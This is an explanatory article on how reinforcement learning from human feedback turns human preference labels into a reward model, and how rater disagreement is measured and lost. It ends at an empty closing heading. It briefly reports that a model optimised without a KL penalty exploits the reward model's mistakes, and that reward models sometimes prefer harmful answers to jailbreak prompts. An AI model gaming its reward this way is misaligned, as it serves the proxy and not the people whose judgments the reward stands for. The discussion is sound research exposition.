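# Diversity and convergence of human preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback

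## From human judgments to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as a kind reply or a fair summary of a political dispute. People read two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard form of the method in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous later that year.

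People differ in which answers they prefer, but the reward model gives each answer a single score. How much the scores reflect these differences therefore depends on what developers do at each earlier step.

### The pipeline

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of a user who writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. This message is the prompt, and the model generates candidate responses to it. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another is warmer and suggests that they run through the slides once and then allow themselves to rest. A rater, a person who judges model responses for a dataset, reads both and records a judgment, called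 a preference label.

The simplest label records which of two responses a rater prefers. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no neutral midpoint. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses make 36 pairs). Before training, developers usually discard most of this detail and keep only which response won. As Lambert points out in the book's chapter on preference data, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the responses may be wrong.

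If several raters judged the same pair, developers need a rule to aggregate their labels, or combine them into one, such as majority vote or averaging. If only one rater judged the pair, nobody can know whether a second rater would have disagreed.

### The formula behind the reward

The labels then train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any prompt and response, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

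P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of responses A and B to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 if it is higher by 2. Adding ten to every reward leaves the probability unchanged, because the formula depends only on the difference between rewards. The formula also has no variable for the person judging.

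Training fits the rewards to the labels. Write A for the response that the rater chose and B for the one the rater rejected. The loss on that label, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(A preferred to B) = log(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it puts it behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the average over the whole dataset.

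Suppose ten raters compare the two replies to the panicking user, and seven choose the warm one. If all ten labels enter training, the average loss on this pair is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.7, which corresponds to a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer takes a majority vote first, only one label remains, in favour of the warm reply. The loss then keeps falling as that reply's lead grows, because the three dissenting votes no longer limit it. Even when all ten labels are used, a lead of 0.85 could mean either that seven raters in ten firmly prefer warmth or that all ten lean mildly towards it.

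In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r over prompts x and the responses y that the model writes. The second is a penalty based on KL, which measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers add it because the reward is only a proxy, and a model trained to maximize the reward without a penalty ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Raters take no part in this stage, and the reward model's score is used in place of all their judgments.

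### Where variety can drop out

Differences between people can be lost at five points between collecting human judgments and producing a reward model. The first is the set of candidate responses, since raters can't choose an answer the model didn't generate. The second is the hiring of raters. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) found that nearly all the recent papers relied on crowdworkers. The third is the form of the question. They also found that most studies gave raters no way to say that neither response was good. The fourth is cleaning and merging the data, when developers can remove dissent by filtering out items with high disagreement or keeping only the majority's choice. The fifth is scoring, because each response gets a single score for everybody.

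### Human labels in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF made up most of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from raw text. It is now one of several post-training methods. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards computed by a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests. For many other tasks they use AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater, sometimes guided by written principles (Anthropic calls its list a constitution) or by a rubric, a checklist of criteria for one prompt. Lower cost explains much of this shift. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

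AI developers still use human preference labels. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* of November 2025 lists human-preference data among the post-training data, and Google (2026) repeats this in its training-data summary for the European Union. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

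Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. If that is right, replacing human raters with a model will make the labels agree more without reducing disagreement among people. The replacement matters most for questions of tone, advice and politics, because no program can check the answers.

### How to measure convergence

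Convergence is the degree to which independent raters give the same item the same label. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters match. James (2026) recommends it only as a baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics. Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance, and two raters who choose between pairs of responses by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

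Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

where po is the observed agreement and pe the agreement to expect by chance. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) spells out the second quantity: for each label, multiply the share of items to which the first rater gave it by the share to which the second rater gave it, then add up the products. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

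Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 pairs, so po = 0.70. Each chooses A 55% of the time and B 45%, so pe = 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. Their agreement is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect, much lower than the 70% figure suggests. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale classes this kappa as "fair", though James warns that not all researchers accept such thresholds, especially for subjective tasks.

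Kappa depends heavily on how often each label occurs. If the 30 split pairs stay the same but both raters choose A on 67 of the others and B on only 3, raw agreement is still 70%. Each rater now chooses A 82% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 70.5% and kappa falls just below zero. This is seldom a problem when the responses in each pair are in random order, because A and B win about equally often. It is a much bigger problem for labels such as "harmful", which may apply to only a few items. Kappas from datasets with different label frequencies are also hard to compare.

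Plain kappa also treats every mismatch alike. On a graded scale that seems too harsh, since "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" are close. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close answers, with a penalty that grows in proportion to either the distance between the two answers or its square. On an eight-point scale without a tie, answers of 4 and 5 are neighbours, so weighted kappa counts them as almost agreeing, but they become opposite labels once the developers reduce the scale to a winner. Answers of 1 and 4 are far apart on the scale but become the same label in training. A reported kappa should therefore come with a note of whether it describes the raters' original answers or the reduced labels.

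Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. Alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing labels, which suits preference datasets, where few raters see every item. James treats alpha as equivalent to kappa when two raters assign unordered labels to every item. In the example above, alpha is 0.397 and kappa is 0.394; the small difference comes from alpha's correction for sample size.

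Kappa and alpha each describe a whole dataset. Shannon entropy can describe a single item:

H = −Σ p · log2(p)

where p is the share of raters who gave a particular label, and the sum runs over the labels. If everyone picks the same response, H is 0 bits. An even split between two responses gives 1 bit, and the seven-to-three split over the panicking user gives 0.88. So entropy can show which prompts divide people, which an average over the dataset hides. It has no correction for chance, however, and it needs several raters per item: with two, it can only be 0 or 1.

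### Three things that look like disagreement

None of these measures depends on why the raters differed. The 30 split pairs in the table could have at least three quite different causes, and kappa would be 0.39 in every case.

The raters may hold different values. One might think an assistant should comfort a frightened user, while the other thinks adults deserve plain speech. Both understood the question and would give the same answer if asked again a week later.

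Raters may also disagree because they read the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Two raters could agree about which reply is warmer and which is more practical, and still choose different replies because they are answering different questions.

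The third possibility is random error. A rater may misclick, get tired, or have no view and pick something because an answer is required. Survey researchers call answers given without a view non-attitudes. The classic evidence for them is Philip Converse's 1964 study, which found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their own earlier answers.

Asking a rater to judge the same item again helps expose random error, which lowers self-consistency, the degree to which a person repeats their judgment. But repetition does not show whether a judgment reflects the rater's values or their interpretation of the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable. To detect such an interpretation, researchers have to ask raters what they took the criterion to mean, or test statistically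 whether the same item works differently for different groups.

The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Pluralistic alignment aims to train models that serve people with different values and preferences, so averaging away differences in value defeats its purpose. If annotators misread a criterion, developers need to ask a better question, because personalised models would learn the misunderstanding as if it were a personal preference. Developers can reduce random error by collecting more labels or leaving some out. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise separates ambiguity, interpretation and differences in value from noise, and adds that how developers aggregate labels determines which interpretations the model can still learn from.

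The boundaries are blurry in practice, because people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object when a rater's choices vary with the wording of the question or the order of the responses, since a model should not learn those effects. Where one response is clearly better, they expect stable preferences and mostly random disagreement, which aggregation handles well. Their doubts concern judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where raters' values are also most likely to differ.

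## What theory says a single reward can preserve

Even with unlimited labels and a perfectly trained reward model, some differences between raters would disappear. Mathematical results describe which ones, and what users may lose as a result.

### Different populations, same reward

By the same arithmetic as for the panicking user, a 60/40 split between responses A and B gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At least three very different populations produce that split:

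- 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.
- Every rater is unsure and picks A six times in ten.
- 20% firmly prefer A, and the other 80% have no preference but toss a coin because the interface demands a choice.

The gap is 0.405 in all three cases, and more raters would only make the estimate more precise. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that, in general, all that comparisons encode about preferences is the pooled probability, for each pair, that one response beats the other.

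Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much this leaves open. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and describe a population with three quantities. The average choice is μ. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between raters' own long-run averages. The third quantity, α, is the share of judgments that are really ties, refusals or cases where the rater can't compare the two. Forced choices without rater identities determine μ, but they leave open every combination of the other two that satisfies

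α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 60/40 split has μ = 0.2, so τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96 and α anything from 0 to 0.8, though they cannot both be at their maximum. In the three populations above, τ is 0.96, 0 and 0.16, and α is 0, 0 and 0.8, respectively. The theorem makes the favorable assumption that undecided raters choose either response with equal probability. If they lean towards the first response shown by an unknown amount, the labels no longer determine even μ.

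Each population calls for a different remedy, and labels of this kind give no basis for choosing one.

Checking a finished model against pooled opinion has the same problem. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two equally large groups, one choosing A 80% of the time and the other 20%, which gives a pooled figure of 50%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences also gives 50%, so it looks perfect overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

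### How optimisation stretches the gap

The standard training objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The odds of A against B are therefore the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). For the 60/40 split, the gap is 0.405 and exp(0.405) is 1.5, so the multiplier is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Multiplier | Share of A if the starting model is even | Share of A if the starting model gives it 10% |
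|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preference. A small β can cause this. At β = 0.1, they note, a preference of just over 70% becomes more than 99%. But they attribute collapse mainly to the starting model, because the KL penalty carries its biases into the trained model even when β is 1 and the reward model is perfect. In the last column of the table, 60% of raters prefer A, but at β = 1 the trained model still writes B 86% of the time.

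When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small open starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the model's relative probabilities for the two responses were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens (word pieces) and shrinks as the text grows. These probabilities are for exact texts, so they don't show how often a whole kind of answer disappears. A model may almost never produce one particular warm reply and still answer warmly most of the time.

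Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), so a 60/40 split in preferences stays 60/40. Applying the bonus to every possible text severely degraded OPT's output. Its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was about 2,344, compared with 7 for standard RLHF. A second version applies the bonus only to texts that are already reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% on Llama and 41% on OPT.

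This method matches the reward model, so it also misses whatever pooling has hidden. It also isn't clear that matching is the right aim. If 60% of users firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, a model that always writes A gives 60% of them what they want, while a model that samples 60/40 satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish reproducing a population's answers in their real proportions from following a perspective the user specifies; when preferences are firm, only the second could satisfy everyone.

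### Three or more responses

With two responses, a reward model can at least reproduce the pooled split. With three it may not be able to. Suppose 60% of raters rank x first, y second and z third, 40% rank them y, z, x, and developers collect equally many labels on each pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the single-score model closest to the pooled choice probabilities, where closeness means low KL divergence and frequently compared pairs count for more. Here the best fit puts y's reward about 0.31 above x's and 1.55 above z's, which gives these probabilities:

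| Choice | Share of raters | Probability under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 60% | 42% |
| x over z | 60% | 78% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

The majority prefers x to y, but the reward model scores y higher. If the starting model is equally likely to write x or y and β = 0.1, the trained language model would write y about 95% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They prove that with unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Here x scores 0.6, since it beats each rival 60% of the time, y scores (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and z scores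 (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

In this example x is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick such an option among the known faults that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. Not everyone would call it a fault here, since every rater ranks y first or second while 40% rank x last.

The influence of z is harder to defend. Everybody prefers y to z, yet x would win if z were not in the dataset. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the ranking of responses depends on how often developers sample each one, even with infinite data. If x and y turn up equally often, y wins only when z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. They also modelled comparisons from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely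 they were to consider an electric vehicle, and found that shifting a fifth of the sampling weight between the answers changed the Borda winner.

Borda voting also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer z to y, y's count would fall to 0.4 and x would win.

### Strength of preference

Choices between responses also don't show how strongly people prefer one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives lower scores to responses that mention it, even though the information matters a great deal to poorer applicants and barely inconveniences the rest.

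They prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility (how much a response is worth to people, averaged over everyone) from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. Standard training does rank them correctly if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The ranking is therefore at risk when disagreement centres on particular responses, as with the grant. They also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous in other settings.

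Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a distribution of possible rewards for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs probabilities over fixed reward levels. Training fits these outputs to the labels using the probability that a reward drawn at random from the chosen response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's. Developers can then treat a wide distribution as a sign that something outside the data is affecting the labels.

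They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The range also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of them. The version with fixed reward levels did so on 13% when it scored each response near the bottom of its range, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

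This is good evidence that the method can detect mixed instructions, but weaker evidence that it can detect mixed populations, which the test did not include. A wide range also can't show whether raters disagree with one another or are each unsure, because training uses the same anonymous choices as before.

### One model for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They assume a finite number of groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, with rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text. The weights φ of the pooled reward then differ from group u's own weights φ_u by at least

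‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the labels and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. ε measures how far the group's choices stand out: it is their distance from those of some reference group, minus the largest such distance for any other group. The minimum error is therefore larger for small and unusual groups. From it they derive a minimum loss for the group once the language model has trained on the pooled reward.

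The theorem measures that loss against a model trained for the group alone. When groups want different things, any shared model does worse than this for at least one group, so part of the loss comes from sharing a model at all.

Their alternative sorts raters into clusters, fits a reward model to each, and trains the language model to help whichever cluster is worst off. A theorem by Shirali and colleagues counts against this approach, because it shows that comparisons can support only weighted sums of the groups' rewards. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so raising all of one group's rewards by the same amount can change which group counts as worst off. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs more information to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

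Chakraborty and colleagues also used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, it predicted only 42% of them, which is worse than guessing.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training at least produces a model that serves people well on average. They measure the shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

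They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows an individual Bradley–Terry model. A number s, the same for everybody, sets how firmly choices follow utility. (They write β for it, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each person gives one comparison on a prompt with many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

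even with unlimited people. At s = 1, someone choosing between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At s = 5 they pick it 99% of the time and the bound is 2.5. Firmer choices make matters worse because a near-certain choice reveals little about how much the person cares.

The proof uses a population that looks evenly split on every comparison. Take s = 5, and suppose about a fifth of people value response a at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group chooses a 99% of the time, and the second, being nearly indifferent, still chooses it 38% of the time. Pooled together, a wins half its comparisons, as every other response does, so the labels can't distinguish it. But its average utility is 0.2, two and a half times the 0.08 that the others provide.

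Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without the KL penalty, its distortion at high s is at least about s, which is twice the minimum, and at most on the order of s². With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It uses no rewards and instead searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average.

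The exponential result depends on nearly all comparisons involving a response that the starting model hardly ever writes. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the ones that matter. Developers who draw candidate responses from the starting model avoid this problem. For that case, Gölz and colleagues give only a lower bound of about s on RLHF's distortion and leave the exact value open.

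In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the analysis to a model that can respond differently to different groups of users. With one comparison per user, their method approaches the same bound within every group at once. No method can guarantee better when group membership reveals nothing about preferences. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response, distortion can approach 1. They tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method, so the loss can be modest for real preferences.

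### What a second label adds

Many of these limits apply to anonymous labels, with one from each rater. A second label from the same rater can help even when it concerns a different pair: Shirali and colleagues use such labels to correct part of the error in estimating average reward. A second label on the same pair would separate the three populations described at the start. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

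(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement of one rater with themselves) = τ/2

With a 60/40 split, two raters disagree 48% of the time in all three populations. A rater who judges the same pair twice would never give different answers in the first population, but would do so 48% of the time in the second and 40% in the third. An option to abstain would measure α directly. A developer needs both repeated judgments and the option to abstain to recover all three quantities.

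The formula assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first, so if raters remember their earlier choice and repeat it, their preferences will seem firmer than they are. A large τ also does not prove that raters' values differ, since consistent misreadings add to it too.

No theorem gives the value of τ, ε or s for real raters. Saravanan and colleagues validated their results on synthetic data, and the larger tests of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The mathematics holds whether raters nearly all agree, in which case a single reward loses very little, or split into groups that consistently disagree. Finding out which is the case requires labels from several people on the same responses.

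## How often raters agree on the same responses

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so evidence on agreement comes from samples that developers gave to several raters as a quality check and from a few datasets in which several raters labeled every item.

### The first agreement rates

OpenAI published some of the earliest figures in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of InstructGPT. Raters picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. Two raters made the same pick 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The researchers themselves agreed 60% of the time, according to *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023).

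Later papers reported how often raters agreed on which of two responses was better, where chance agreement is 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) covers summaries of online posts, and *WebGPT* (2021) covers answers a model researched on the web. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covers general requests, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers open-ended conversation.

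| Paper | Who is compared | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater and rater | 72–73% |
| | Rater and researcher | 73–77% |
| | Researcher and researcher | 73% |
| *WebGPT* | Rater and rater | 73% |
| | Rater and researcher | 74% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters who produced the training data | 73% |
| | Other raters | 77% |
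| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Rater and researcher | 63% |

OpenAI called InstructGPT's rates "quite high", while Anthropic called its own "poor". If raters choose each side half the time, InstructGPT's 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26. How the companies managed their raters may explain part of the gap. For the summaries, OpenAI kept raters who agreed with its researchers and discussed hard cases with them. Anthropic let crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, and chose its regular workers for the quality of their dialogues. But the InstructGPT raters who skipped the screening test agreed with each other more than those who passed it, which is evidence against the simple explanation that selection produces agreement.

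Agreement also depends on how similar the responses are. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest summary comparisons, between a model's summary and a human one, and on about 65% of the hardest, between two summaries from the same trained model. After discussing cases, they agreed on about 95%. Much of their disagreement was therefore probably due to oversight or misreading, though some researchers may have simply deferred to their colleagues.

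Average agreement of 73% could come from different kinds of datasets. Raters might split 84 to 16 on every pair, or they might agree completely on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two ratings per pair are not enough to tell these cases apart.

### Four raters on the same pair

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had published only aggregated labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Each rater either declared a tie or picked the better response and marked it as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

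A pair counts as diverging here if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged, including the high-disagreement pairs that HelpSteer2's public release leaves out. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was still low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The difference is hard to interpret because the datasets differ in their raters, prompts and form of question.

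To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then tagged 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the list consistently, and their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages of pairs with each cause add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
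|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

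Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server; one response described itself as a server and the other began to act like one. Disagreement about safety appears only in MultiPref, which includes prompts that Anthropic's raters wrote to provoke harmful answers.

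Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. The tags support this only in part. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, so a visible difference in length may not have decided the choice. The "errors" in the list are errors in the responses, and no entry covers raters who misclicked or stopped paying attention, so the list can't show how common that was. The strongest result is that pairs that divided raters usually contain something careful people could reasonably disagree about.

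### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect these divisions. They trained several models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using either aggregated labels or every individual label. One, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters had significant preferences for different responses.

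Training on every label, which in theory lets the reward gap shrink when raters are split, also shrank it when they agreed. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence in its own choice fell from 79% to 67%. A small reward gap also failed to identify the divided pairs. When it was used to detect them, Bradley–Terry models had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they had trained on. AUROC here is the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

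Like the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, their alternative predicts a range of rewards, but it also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and predicted choices as accurately as the standard model. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how raters' scores spread over the five levels reached 0.65. The text of two responses therefore holds some information about whether people will disagree, but the best detector still gets the order wrong in more than a third of such comparisons.

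AI judges, the language models that many developers use in place of raters, were no better at recognising when raters disagreed. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. Its choices also followed a consistent pattern. When raters were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, it picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it picked the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and the other 12%.

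Zhang and colleagues used their detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. A judge with this preference gives lower scores to a model trained to refuse whenever some people think it should, even though developers may have good reasons to train it that way. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks.

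### Different labels, same ranking

Two of MultiPref's four raters per pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two pools. MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within each pool do not vary, but the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. (A tie counts as a third label here, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier 73%.)

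Each pool had only two raters, so a split left no majority. Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs on which the two raters in each pool agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, a second dataset, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

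Across all 10,461 pairs, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst treats split pools. The 2.5% comes from counting every split pool as a tie. It covers the same 265 or so contradictory pairs as the 9.2%, but as a share of all pairs instead of only the unanimous ones.

It is also unclear whether expertise explains the difference between the pools, because two pairs of raters from a single crowd would sometimes contradict each other too. In the two imaginary datasets with 73% agreement, two such pairs would pick opposite winners on 7% and 11% of the items on which each pair agreed internally, and Jha's 9.2% falls between those figures. MultiPref could provide a control by pairing each expert with a crowdworker and checking whether the two mixed pairs contradict each other as often as the expert pair and the crowdworker pair do.

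Despite these disagreements, both pools ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, and the rankings also matched on MT-Bench. This is possible because opposite labels can cancel out. Suppose models X and Y are compared on 1,000 prompts and the pools choose opposite winners on 92 of them. If the crowdworkers choose X on 46 of the 92 and Y on the rest, X wins equally often in both pools. If they choose X on 60 and Y on 32, X's win rate is 2.8 percentage points higher among crowdworkers. A ranking changes only if such a shift is larger than the gap between two models.

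In MultiPref, switching pools changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Jha estimates that a shift of this size would have a 0.28 probability of reordering six evenly spaced models and a 0.86 probability of reordering ten, and would almost certainly reorder twenty. Jha considers these minimums because models on real leaderboards are closer together.

The numbers for larger leaderboards are less reliable than they look. Jha relies on them because resampling the real data also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. But the real models are not evenly spaced. Two are only 0.8 points apart, and Jha's calculation gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. Applied to all the real gaps, the same formula predicts a change about 60% of the time, about twice the rate from resampling. The ten-model figure could therefore be too high, although a crowded leaderboard does depend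 more on who did the rating.

Anyone who uses the labels individually can't rely on this cancellation. Jha tested three AI judges, and all of them agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans its developers hired. But this effect is small compared with other problems. The judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the responses. Jha suspects that reward models are also sensitive to the choice of raters, but did not test this.

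### Whether expertise brings agreement

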